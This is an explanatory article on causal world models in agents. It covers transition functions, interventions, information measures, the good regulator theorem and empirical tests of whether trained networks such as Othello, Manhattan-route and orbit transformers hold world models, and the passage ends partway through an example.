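# Causal world models in agents and what it costs to learn them

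## Environments, policies and causal models

A causal world model is the information an agent needs to predict how its own actions, and other changes from outside, would affect its surroundings. An agent here is any system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a warehouse robot, a chess program or a language model operating a computer. Some agents have an explicit model, in the form of a simulator they run before acting. Others have no identifiable simulator, but their choices may still depend on the same information.

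Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, provides the standard description of agents and environments. Causal inference explains what it means to change something from outside, and information theory provides the bit, the unit for measuring what an agent knows. Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent could do without an internal one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, have since proved that agents need one if they cope with many kinds of change, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, have proved the same for agents that reach many kinds of goal.

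### A machine with four buttons

A simple example of an environment is a machine with four buttons and four components, A, B, C and D, each either on or off. The agent presses one button at a time. Each press updates every component, and a component's new setting depends on the button and on the previous settings of two components. A's new setting depends on A and B, B's on B and C, C's on C and D, and D's on D and A.

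These pairs stay the same whichever button the agent presses, but the button determines the rule that turns a pair's current settings into a component's new setting. For instance, A might come on under button 1 when exactly one of A and B is on, and under button 2 only when both are. In a deterministic version of the machine, the rule fixes the new setting. In a noisy version, it fixes only the probability that the component comes on (say 90% in one case and 10% in another), and each component's new setting is drawn independently. At first, the agent knows neither the wiring nor the rules.

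### States, actions and policies

A state is a description of the environment at one moment. The machine's state is the setting of all four components, such as A and C on with B and D off, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. An action is something the agent can do in a state, here pressing one of the buttons.

Researchers usually want a state to satisfy the Markov assumption, which means that once the present state is known, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the next state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey of methods for planning under uncertainty, sets out this assumption. It points out that the Markov property belongs to the model and not to the system itself, and that a modeller can often restore it by enlarging the state. For example, if the machine had a hidden counter that disabled button 3 after every tenth press, the four settings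 would no longer be enough, and a modeller would have to add the counter to the state.

The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The usual notation is P(s'|s,a), where s is the present state, a the action and s' the next state. For the machine it is a table with 64 rows, one for each combination of state and button, and each row spreads a total probability of 1 over the 16 possible next states. Because chance acts on each component separately, every entry is a product of four simpler probabilities:

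P(s'|s,a) = P(A'|A,B,a) × P(B'|B,C,a) × P(C'|C,D,a) × P(D'|D,A,a)

A prime (') marks a setting after the press. The transition structure consists of the transition function and the wiring, meaning which variables affect which.

A controlled Markov process consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, and it contains no goal. Adding a reward, a number that scores each step, makes it a Markov decision process, the more familiar object in reinforcement learning. The designer of the machine might give the agent 1 point after every press that leaves all four components on. Another designer might reward the opposite, but the transition function would be the same, so an agent can use a model of the transition function to pursue goals it has never encountered.

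A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so the same agent can respond differently to "turn everything on" and "turn on A, then turn off D". The second instruction has two sub-goals in sequence. Richens, Abel and their co-authors call the number of sub-goals the depth of the goal, written n. Goal depth differs from the horizon H, which is the number of steps over which the agent plans or is scored. A goal of depth 2 may take two presses or fifty.

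Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy earns 6 points on average over a horizon of ten presses and the agent earns 4.5, its regret is 1.5. Richens and colleagues use a relative version for goals that an agent either reaches or misses. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best policy. If the best policy reaches a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. Because regret is relative to what the environment allows, an agent that nearly always fails at a nearly impossible task may have no regret.

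In the same paper, a world model is any approximation of the transition function whose error on each probability stays within a stated bound ε. With ε = 0.05, a true probability of 0.90 may appear in the model as anything from 0.85 to 0.95. The definition concerns predictions of what follows an action, so an internal record of where things currently are would not satisfy it.

### One distribution, two causal graphs

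Someone who calls a model causal is claiming more than that it fits the observations. For example, an inspector who looks into a workshop at random moments might find the fan running and the vent open 40% of the time, the fan stopped and the vent closed 40% of the time, and each of the two mixed cases 10% of the time. The fan then runs half the time, and the vent is open in 80% of the cases when it runs. The draught from the fan may push the vent open, or the opening of the vent may trip a switch that starts the fan.

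A Bayesian network represents such possibilities with a graph and a set of probabilities. The graph's arrows run between variables and never form a loop. Each variable has a probability given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of values. If X is the fan and Y is the vent, the graph X→Y factors the inspector's figures as P(X)P(Y|X), and the graph Y→X factors them as P(Y)P(X|Y). These products are equal by the rules of probability, so the inspector cannot tell the two graphs apart by making more visits.

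Now somebody switches the fan on by hand. This is an intervention, written do(X=1), where 1 means on. Richens and Everitt call a Bayesian network causal if, for every such intervention, we get the right answer by deleting the factor for the variable the intervention sets and keeping all the others. Under X→Y, we delete P(X) and keep P(Y|X), so the vent is open with probability 0.8. Under Y→X, we delete P(X|Y) and keep P(Y), so the vent is open with probability 0.5, the same as if nobody had touched the fan. A thermostat the inspector has never noticed may instead control both devices, in which case neither responds to the other.

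| What drives what | Vent open when the inspector sees the fan running | Vent open after someone switches the fan on | Fan running after someone props the vent open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan drives vent (X→Y) | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Vent drives fan (Y→X) | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Thermostat drives both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The observation column is the same in every row, so observation alone cannot distinguish the three cases. A single well-chosen experiment is not always enough either. Switching on the fan distinguishes X→Y from the other two cases, but only propping open the vent distinguishes those two from each other.

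Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) restates the theorem that, without hidden common causes, two graphs imply the same independences among their variables exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. In a v-structure, two variables with no direct link each have an arrow into a third. For example, if two unconnected switches both feed one lamp, the switches are independent, but they become dependent once we know whether the lamp is on. This pattern shows that both arrows point to the lamp. A v-structure needs three variables, so independences can't reveal the direction of the arrow between the fan and the vent.

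A soft intervention replaces the rule by which a variable gets its value, rather than fixing the value itself, as when an engineer fits the vent with a stiffer spring. Richens and Everitt work mainly with local interventions, which transform a variable without reference to any other, for example by forcing it on or reversing the setting it would have had. They do so because an experimenter can reverse the vent without knowing which way the causal arrow between vent and fan runs, whereas making the vent follow the fan presupposes that the vent does not already drive the fan.

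Researchers disagree about whether causal questions require special notation. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do-notation, has held that statistical vocabulary cannot answer causal questions, while the statistician Andrew Gelman has called the added causal apparatus baffling. In *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) show that causal questions can be answered without the notation, using an ordinary joint distribution over two worlds, the observed one and the one after the intervention, with explicit assumptions about what the two have in common. They accept that the answers depend heavily on those assumptions. The dispute is therefore about language, and it does not change the fan and vent example, where P(X,Y) alone does not determine what the switch will do.

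### What a transition function settles and what it leaves open

A transition function is a table of conditional probabilities that also contains causal information, most importantly about the effects of actions. If the agent chooses its action and nothing else influences the choice, the row for a state s and an action a gives the effect of taking a in s, written P(s'|s,do(a)).

That reading depends on how the agent got the figures. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a toy example of a store whose stock each day is either full or low. A hidden factor, present on 90% of days, affects both the manager's decision to order and the next day's stock. When stock is low and the manager does not order, an onlooker finds the stock full the next day only 10% of the time. An agent that takes over the store and does not order on low-stock days finds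 it full the next day 82% of the time. The figures differ because a manager with low stock skips the order only when the hidden factor is absent, so the onlooker never sees what happens without an order on low-stock days when the factor is present.

In the same model, the manager's habits earn a total profit of 1 (with each day counting for 0.9 of the day before), while the best policy earns 8.2. Both the onlooker's table and the agent's satisfy the Markov assumption, and their form doesn't show which is which. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment of this kind in which hidden factors may influence both action and outcome, there is another with the same table for an onlooker but a different one for an agent that acts. A transition function estimated by watching someone else act may therefore be wrong about the effects of the agent's own actions, however long the watching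 went on.

The order of time is also built in. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe an assumption of "forward causality", under which a state never depends directly on a later one. When the fan-and-vent puzzle involves one component now and another after the next press, the order of time rules out one of the two arrows. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) treats a table of transition probabilities as causal when the state describes the system completely, there is no hidden common cause, and the dynamics are Markov.

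Under those conditions, the table also covers many interventions that are not actions. If a technician flips C by hand between presses, the machine is then in another of its 16 states, and the rows for that state give the consequences of each button. Comparing rows also shows which variables directly affect which others. If flipping C doesn't change A's chances under any button and any combination of the other settings, then C does not directly affect A.

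The table may not show how variables affect each other within a single time step. For simplicity, *Engineering Emergence* considers only causal relations between whole states, not the mechanisms of individual parts. Boutilier and colleagues distinguish diachronic arrows, which run from one time step to the next, from synchronic arrows, which connect variables in the same step. Their example is an office robot that spills its coffee with probability 0.3 as it leaves the hallway. If it loses the coffee while carrying mail, it also loses the mail with probability 0.5. A robot that sets out with both therefore keeps both 70% of the time, loses only the coffee 15% of the time and loses both 15% of the time.

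The transition function records only those three percentages, which would also fit if dropping the mail caused the coffee to spill. Putting a lid on the cup to prevent spills would distinguish the two explanations. If the spill causes the robot to drop the mail, the lid keeps the mail safe too, but if the causation runs the other way, the robot still drops the mail 15% of the time. The problem is the same as with the fan and the vent, except that both events now happen within one step, so their order in time can't help to identify the cause. Recording the robot at shorter intervals might show which item it drops first, so whether events fall "within a step" depends partly on the step length the modeller chooses.

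*Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids the gap by assuming that each variable depends only on variables one step earlier. *Causal Markov Decision Processes* (2021) instead adds a causal graph of the transition at every state. The four-component machine is built with no arrows within a step, so its transition function determines its wiring. An agent that did not know the machine lacked such arrows would have to establish or assume this.

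Answering questions about what would have happened on a particular past occasion takes still more information. Suppose A came on after button 1 in the noisy machine. Would it have come on that time under button 2? The answer depends on whether the same chance event would have turned A on under both buttons, and the separate probabilities for each button do not determine that. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) answers such questions by adding explicit noise variables to the decision process, and functions that turn the noise into outcomes.

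### Bits and button presses

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict. A coin with two heads has zero entropy.

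Mutual information, written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity, Y, reduces uncertainty about another, X. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a witness reports the result, correctly 80% of the time whichever way it fell. The uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the report and 0.72 bits after it, so the report provides 0.28 bits about the coin. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin also provides 0.28 bits about the report. The fan and the vent have the same joint probabilities as the coin and the report, so they also share 0.28 bits whichever of them drives the other, which means that the mutual information between two variables is no evidence about the direction of a causal arrow between them.

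We can use these measures to distinguish two costs that are easy to confuse. Knowledge cost is the information, in bits, that an agent must acquire to specify the transition structure to a stated accuracy. The definition needs a stated accuracy because writing down a probability exactly could take infinitely many digits. Learning cost is the number of interactions with the environment that the agent needs to acquire that information.

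The same amount of knowledge can take very different amounts of experience to acquire. Suppose a coin is weighted to land on one side 90% of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Which side is favoured is 1 bit of knowledge. One toss provides 0.53 bits, and a guess based on the majority of three tosses is right about 97% of the time. If the coin lands on its favoured side only 51% of the time, there is still 1 bit to learn, but a toss provides about 0.0003 bits, and a guesser needs roughly 6,800 tosses to be right 95% of the time. With the machine, the agent gains experience by pressing buttons, and it may need some presses just to bring the components to a setting it wants to test.

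Several measures in the literature bear on "knowledge cost". Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how many bits an observer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities gains about the environment by learning which policy is optimal for a given reward. This information is generally not enough to determine the whole transition function. Earlier work on how agents gather information uses the mutual information between the unknown parameters of the dynamics and the states an agent expects to see next, which measures how much a planned course of action is likely to teach the agent. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a broader measure, a directed information cost, that allows any way of observing the state and any way of updating beliefs. It reduces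 to the mutual information measure under added assumptions, including that the agent observes the state directly and that its beliefs stay fixed over the steps it is planning.

*The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) penalizes a plan, in bits, according to how far its choices depart from those of a default policy. This penalty does not measure knowledge of the environment, so an agent that already knew every rule of the four-button machine would still incur it each time its plan departed from the default.

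## Deciding what counts as evidence that an agent has a world model

Before counting the bits in an agent's world model, we have to establish that it has one, and good performance isn't enough to do that. Suppose an agent turns on all four components of the button machine as fast as the rules allow from any starting state. It might be following a card that lists which button to press in each of the 16 states. Whoever wrote the card presumably knew what the buttons do. The card carries some information about the machine, of the kind Harwood, Faustino and Altair measured, but nobody could use it to look up what happens after a press, and it doesn't help the agent if someone asks it to turn A off.

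People who say that an agent has a world model may have any of four claims in mind.

| Claim | In the four-button machine | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent represents the present state | Something inside the agent tracks whether C is on | An observer can read the state from the agent's internals, and the agent responds alike to different histories that end in the same state |
| It can predict the next state | It has the chances of each component coming on after each button | Its predictions match what happens, in rare states as well as common ones |
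| It predicts correctly under interventions | It can tell what button 2 will do after a technician flips C or rewires B | Its predictions still match after outside changes that its experience did not include |
| It uses the prediction to choose actions | It presses button 2 because it expects A to come on | Altering the prediction, and nothing else, alters the choice to suit |

Each claim is stronger than the one above it only if it includes the claims above it, since an agent can act on wrong predictions. Richens and colleagues count only prediction as a world model, and only prediction under interventions as a causal one. Use is the hardest claim to establish because an agent can have a good model and still act from habit, as a driver who knows the whole town may take the same road home every night.

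### Brooks and the robot that looks

In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", Brooks rejected internal models because a robot can always look at its surroundings, whereas a stored description of them may be wrong or out of date. He thought intelligent behaviour could emerge from loops that connect perception directly to action.

The argument has considerable practical support. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life researchers have built many systems that do their tasks with apparently no model. Richens and his co-authors reject Brooks's conclusion but grant that agents without an explicit model now generalize across a wide range of tasks.

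However, an agent can learn only the current state of the world by looking at it. An agent that can see the four components has no need to remember their settings, but the settings don't show what button 3 will do. The agent could press it and find out. Trying an action to see what happens is sensible when mistakes do little harm, but not at the top of a staircase. The agent could also have reflexes, shaped by earlier trial and error, that make it press the right button without representing the result. Brooks could fairly say that such an agent has no model inside it. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about multi-step goals is compatible with that, because it concerns what an outsider could work out from the agent's policy.

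### What the good regulator theorem proves

Two decades before Brooks's paper, the control and communication theorists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby offered a proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it (*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, 1970). They concluded from this that a brain, to the extent that it keeps its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

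Conant and Ashby's proof concerns a system, a regulator and an outcome. The system's state S varies at random, the regulator responds with R, and S and R together determine the outcome Z. In a heated room, S might be the weather, R the heater setting and Z the indoor temperature. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal when the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is as low as possible. A regulator can therefore be optimal by keeping the outcome constant at any value. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which would be a success under this definition.

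Suppose the regulator sometimes gives two different responses to the same system state, and the responses lead to different outcomes. If it instead always gave the response in that state that leads to the more likely outcome overall, or either response if the outcomes are equally likely, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall. The original regulator was therefore not optimal. The 2024 explanation gives an example with three equally likely system states. The regulator always produces outcome z₁ in two of them and tosses a coin between z₁ and z₃ in the third. Outcome z₁ then occurs 5/6 of the time and z₃ occurs 1/6 of the time, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always produces z₁, the entropy drops to zero.

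When two responses lead to the same outcome, a regulator can choose between them at random without doing any worse. Conant and Ashby treat this randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it by settling on one response. The simplest optimal regulator then gives exactly one response to each system state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

The theorem guarantees only that function, and a constant function qualifies. If button 4 switches every component off regardless of its previous setting, an agent that always presses button 4 keeps the outcome constant with no randomness. It therefore meets the theorem's conditions, even though its choice of button has zero mutual information with the state. A regulator that merely copies the system's state also qualifies as a model, and because the regulator in the proof sees the state directly, it doesn't have to infer anything.

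Conant and Ashby remarked that one could make practically any such claim true by adjusting the definitions, though they thought their own definition was worth singling out. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that their definition is far too permissive because it covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem can't be evidence that successful agents have one. He makes the same objection to the internal model principle, which people also cite as proof that optimal agents need models.

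### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, first drops the assumption that the regulator observes the system's state. The regulator receives only some data X, and it tries to maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. He shows that the simplest optimal regulator behaves exactly like one that calculates the probability of each system state given X (the posterior distribution) and then acts on that alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this version to outcomes that are partly random. A regulator could behave this way without actually calculating the posterior, so Wentworth adds further conditions.

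In the full version, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator receives X and stores a summary of it, M. It then receives more data, Y, which determines the "game" it must play, and it acts on M and Y without going back to X. The regulator must play optimally while storing as little as possible. The games must also vary enough that whenever two values of X lead to different posteriors, the best strategy differs between them in at least one game.

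The proof is short if we assume, as Wentworth does for simplicity, that there is only one optimal strategy. When two values of X lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same problem in every game, so storing any difference between them would waste memory. If the posteriors differ, the optimal play differs in at least one game, so the regulator has to store something different for each value. M therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior, and anyone who knew the encoding could recover either from the other.

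For example, suppose our agent glances at the four components and then loses sight of them. It then hears an instruction and has one button press to carry it out. If the only instruction it ever hears is "everything off", it can forget what it saw and press button 4. If the instructions vary, it has to remember more of the state, because it doesn't know in advance which part will matter.

This supports the claim that the agent represents the present state. The proof would also cover prediction if S included the machine's unknown rules as well as its settings, because the agent would then have to store what it had learned about the buttons. But the conditions are hard for a real system to meet, since a trained network rarely plays perfectly and has no obvious reason to store the bare minimum. Wentworth's result explains that an agent would keep a model because it has to remember things before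 it knows what they are for, but it does not provide a test to run on a particular agent.

### Fitting beliefs to choices

Another way to attribute a model to an agent is to interpret its behaviour. Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model of its environment. The model is part of the observer's account of the agent. Representation theorems in decision theory are older results of a similar kind. In the best known, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's preferences among possible acts obey certain axioms of rationality, they determine a utility function and a set of probabilities, and the agent chooses as if it were using these to maximize expected utility.

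The probabilities come entirely from the agent's preferences. If a gambler will pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar when a coin lands heads, we can infer that they think heads has about a 90% chance (treating small sums of money as a stand-in for utility). We would infer the same even if the coin were fair or had two tails. Richens and colleagues consider the extreme case of an agent that chooses every action at random. A theorist may be able to fit a utility function and a world model to its behaviour, even though choosing at random requires no knowledge of the environment.

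To show that an agent has learned something true, we have to check it against the environment, for instance by measuring how often the agent succeeds there. The method Richens and his co-authors use to recover transition probabilities does this. They also consider an agent that does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, however it performs in reality. The same method then recovers that model, whether it is right or wrong. This requires less information about the agent's preferences than Savage's approach, which needs a complete ranking of its possible acts, because a policy shows only which act the agent most prefers.

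### Reading a board from a network

Researchers can also look inside a trained neural network. They often use a probe, a small predictive model trained to read some fact about the world from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. In the classic example, from 2022, Li and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The networks learned to predict the next move. They predicted legal moves well, and a probe could recover the position on the board from their activations. This was evidence that the networks represented the present state of the game.

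The difficulty is that researchers train the probe too, using the right answers. Suppose a network that watches the deterministic version of the four-button machine stores only the starting state and the list of buttons pressed since, not whether C is on. A powerful enough probe could learn the machine's rules from its training examples, apply them to the stored information and give the right answer for C. The knowledge of how the machine works would then be in the probe. Richens and colleagues describe this as an ambiguity about whether the agent, the probe or both together encode the model.

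Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by restricting the probe to simple functions, such as weighted sums, and by running it on an untrained network for comparison. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did both in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using networks that give directions around Manhattan. Their probe identified the current intersection 10% of the time from an untrained network and more than 90% of the time from trained ones, so training had made most of that information recoverable by a simple probe.

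A researcher who uses a probe has already decided what to look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which probes of Othello networks gave different results depending on whether the researchers used the standard board or inverted it according to whose turn it was. When a probe can read several descriptions of the state from the same activations, it can't show which one the network uses.

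### Editing the representation

Researchers can test what a network uses by editing its activations to represent a different board, then checking whether its moves change as if a disc had really changed. Richens and colleagues object that this test risks circularity, because it may presuppose the causal world model it is meant to detect. They argue that the test assumes the agent will adapt its behaviour appropriately when a variable is changed from outside. By the theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that does this well for enough changes must already have a causal world model.

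The objection is strongest against a researcher who assumes the adaptation without measuring it. Measuring it requires assuming less, because the network might ignore the edit or respond to it wrongly, and either result would count against the hypothesis.

Even so, a successful edit doesn't necessarily show that an agent uses predictions. Suppose a researcher takes the agent that follows the 16-line card and changes its internal record of C from off to on. The agent will press the button listed on a different line, just as it would if C had really come on, without predicting anything. The edit shows that the agent uses a representation of the present state. To show that it uses predictions, the researcher would have to find where the agent represents the result of pressing button 2, change that representation without changing the record of the present state, and see whether the agent stops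 choosing button 2.

Tests based on behaviour alone do not need a probe, but they have limits too. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Their method may also miss an accurate model in an agent that plans badly, because the agent could perform too poorly for the theorem to apply, while a probe might still find the model.

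### A map of Manhattan

The simplest behavioural test of a network trained on sequences is whether its next move is legal. Vafa et al. show how weak this test can be with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions may also allow the same moves for the next hundred turns before they differ in which moves are legal.

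Their alternative compares longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a network with a sound model should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If two sequences lead to different states, the network should identify continuations that are legal after one but not the other, which they call distinction.

They tried these tests on taxi directions in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in their data. They trained transformers on three kinds of turn-by-turn routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. On pairs of intersections that did not appear in training, the transformers gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

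The last column of the table gives the results of a test with detours. At random moments, the experimenters replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination.

| Routes in training | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
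| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The 100% figures for legal turns are rounded, as no network was perfect. A perfect model would score 1 on both compression and distinction. The two networks trained on shortest paths pass the older tests easily but do badly on the new ones. A probe can usually recover the taxi's location, but the networks often allow different continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The evidence that they represent the state is therefore mixed.

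A detour is an intervention because the experimenters choose the turn instead of the network. When they replaced just 1% of turns, the shortest-path network's rate of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 93% of the time when they replaced half the turns. This supports the claim that the random-walk network predicts correctly under interventions, but only for changes to the taxi's route, since the streets stayed the same. The variety of its training routes may be only part of the reason it did better, because it also trained on more of them. It had 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-path network and 31 million for the noisy one.

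Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. Their procedure placed every intersection in its true location and added a false street only when no real one could explain a route. Even so, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers above other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone can't explain the network's map.

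The same tests separated two of the 2022 Othello networks that the older tests had rated about equally. The network trained on synthetic games did well on both compression and distinction, and it played almost perfectly after detours. The network trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as a detour came. The evidence for the 2022 finding is therefore much stronger for the first network.

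Language models showed a similar pattern on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating, but its compression score was 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### Kepler without Newton

An agent may predict events accurately without having learned the law behind them. Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's laws explained those shapes and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. Vafa and colleagues (2025) test for this difference by examining how a network learns something new. They train the network further on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the state, then see how it answers for other inputs, and repeat this with many such sets. A network that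 organizes its inputs by state should give matching answers to inputs in the same state and usually different answers to inputs in different states.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. It was then given 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for states that were very similar.

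Next, they trained the network to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers got a different formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was the cosine of a cosine of a mass and did not include distance. When they ran the same search on a comparison model that had the true state as its input, they recovered Newton's law every time.

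The researchers found similar weaknesses with Othello. They tested whether transformers gave matching answers to game transcripts that led to the same board, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer trained on games scored 0.703, and one with no prior training on games scored 0.708, so learning to predict moves had not improved the score. When the researchers trained networks to output the board itself, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the true one. They had apparently kept what they needed to predict the next move and lost some of the rest. Networks that did better on the inductive-bias measures also did better at new tasks, such as judging which player had more discs.

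There is still strong evidence that the orbit network predicts the next state, at least for solar systems like those in its training. The experiment counts against the further assumption that it does so using masses and forces. That would matter for interventions. Predicting what happens if the sun's mass doubles halfway through an orbit requires something equivalent to Newton's law, and a network that only continues familiar orbits may be unable to do it. The evidence is indirect, though, because the force task does not change anything in the solar system. Further training also alters the network, so some of the failures may come from how the researchers retrained it.

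### Exploring without a goal

In these experiments, the researchers chose the data that each network learned from. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, let the agent gather its own. In their procedure, WorldTest, the tester tells the agent what type of question to expect but not the question itself. The agent then explores an environment for as long as it likes, with no reward, and can reset the environment to try something again. When the agent is ready, the tester gives it a modified version of the environment with an explicit objective and scores only what it does there.

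AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks in each. In masked-frame prediction, the agent sees a partly hidden recording and must fill in the hidden parts of the last frame. This tests whether it can use what it has learned about the dynamics to infer a state it can't see. In change detection, the rules of the world change at some point, and the agent must report the first step that breaks the original rules. In the four-button machine, an agent could do this if it knew that button 1 should have turned A on and saw A stay off. Success shows that the agent can predict the next state under the old rules, but not that it could have said in advance what the change would do.

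The planning task comes closest to testing whether an agent uses its predictions to choose actions. The agent has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a target arrangement it did not know while exploring, so it can't have prepared the equivalent of the 16-line card for that target. But the score depends only on the agent's behaviour, so it can't show how the agent arrived at its plan.

Warrier and colleagues gave the tasks to 517 people and five leading AI models, and the people did substantially better. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how people and models explore and in how they revise their beliefs. A low score may therefore mean that an agent never tried the actions that would have revealed the rules, or that it tried them and drew the wrong conclusions. The five models date from 2025, and AI systems have since made large gains on ARC-AGI-3, another set of unfamiliar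 interactive environments, so the gap may now be smaller.

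## Recovering a causal graph from an agent that adapts to interventions

Detours in Manhattan and altered worlds in AutumnBench test how well an agent copes with changes to its surroundings. These tests produce a score, but the tester still has to guess what kind of model the agent has. Richens and Everitt proved their 2024 theorem by giving a procedure that recovers the model itself. A tester tells the agent about a series of changes to its environment, records what it decides after each one, and uses those decisions to work out which variables affect which, and how strongly. The tester never looks inside the agent or observes the variables.

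### The agent's task

The procedure applies to tasks that fit a causal influence diagram, which is a causal Bayesian network with two special variables, a decision D and a utility U. The agent supplies the rule for D, and the arrows into D come from the variables it can see before deciding. U is a number calculated from its parents, one of which is D. The other variables are chance variables, which together make up the environment. If the agent is a doctor, the chance variables might be diseases and symptoms, D a prescription, and U the patient's relief minus the cost of the drug.

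The tester starts out knowing the chance variables and the utility function, but not the arrows between the chance variables or their probabilities. The tester can apply any local intervention, such as forcing a variable to 0 or reversing it, and can hide information the agent would normally see. The tester can also assign probabilities to several interventions and apply one at random, in which case the agent knows the probabilities but not which intervention was applied. Richens and Everitt define a policy oracle as the function that maps each of these shifts to the agent's policy under it.

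They make two assumptions about the task. First, the decision doesn't affect any chance variable that affects the utility, just as a weather forecast doesn't alter the weather. They call such tasks unmediated. Second, no single policy is best for every possible distribution of the chance variables. This excludes the trivial solution that Conant and Ashby's theorem allows, in which an agent always presses button 4.

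### What the theorems guarantee

If an agent acts optimally under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all environments its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly.

No real agent is optimal, so Richens and Everitt also consider one whose regret is at most δ under each shift. Regret is the shortfall in average utility, with utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This agent's policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the error in each probability grows at most in proportion to δ, and the graph may lack some weak arrows.

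They also prove the converse. Anyone with the true causal model can calculate the best policy for any soft intervention and any utility function that depends on the same variables. If each probability in the model is wrong by at most a small ε, regret grows in proportion to ε. The exact result, where ε is zero, was already well known. Together with the other results, the converse implies that a policy that adapts to all these shifts contains the same information as a causal model, including causal relations between variables that the agent never sees.

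### The weight at which a guess switches

Suppose an agent scores 1 point for correctly guessing X, which is either 0 or 1. It can't see X, but 80% of the time, X is 1. The agent therefore guesses 1, from which the tester can infer only that 1 is at least as likely as 0.

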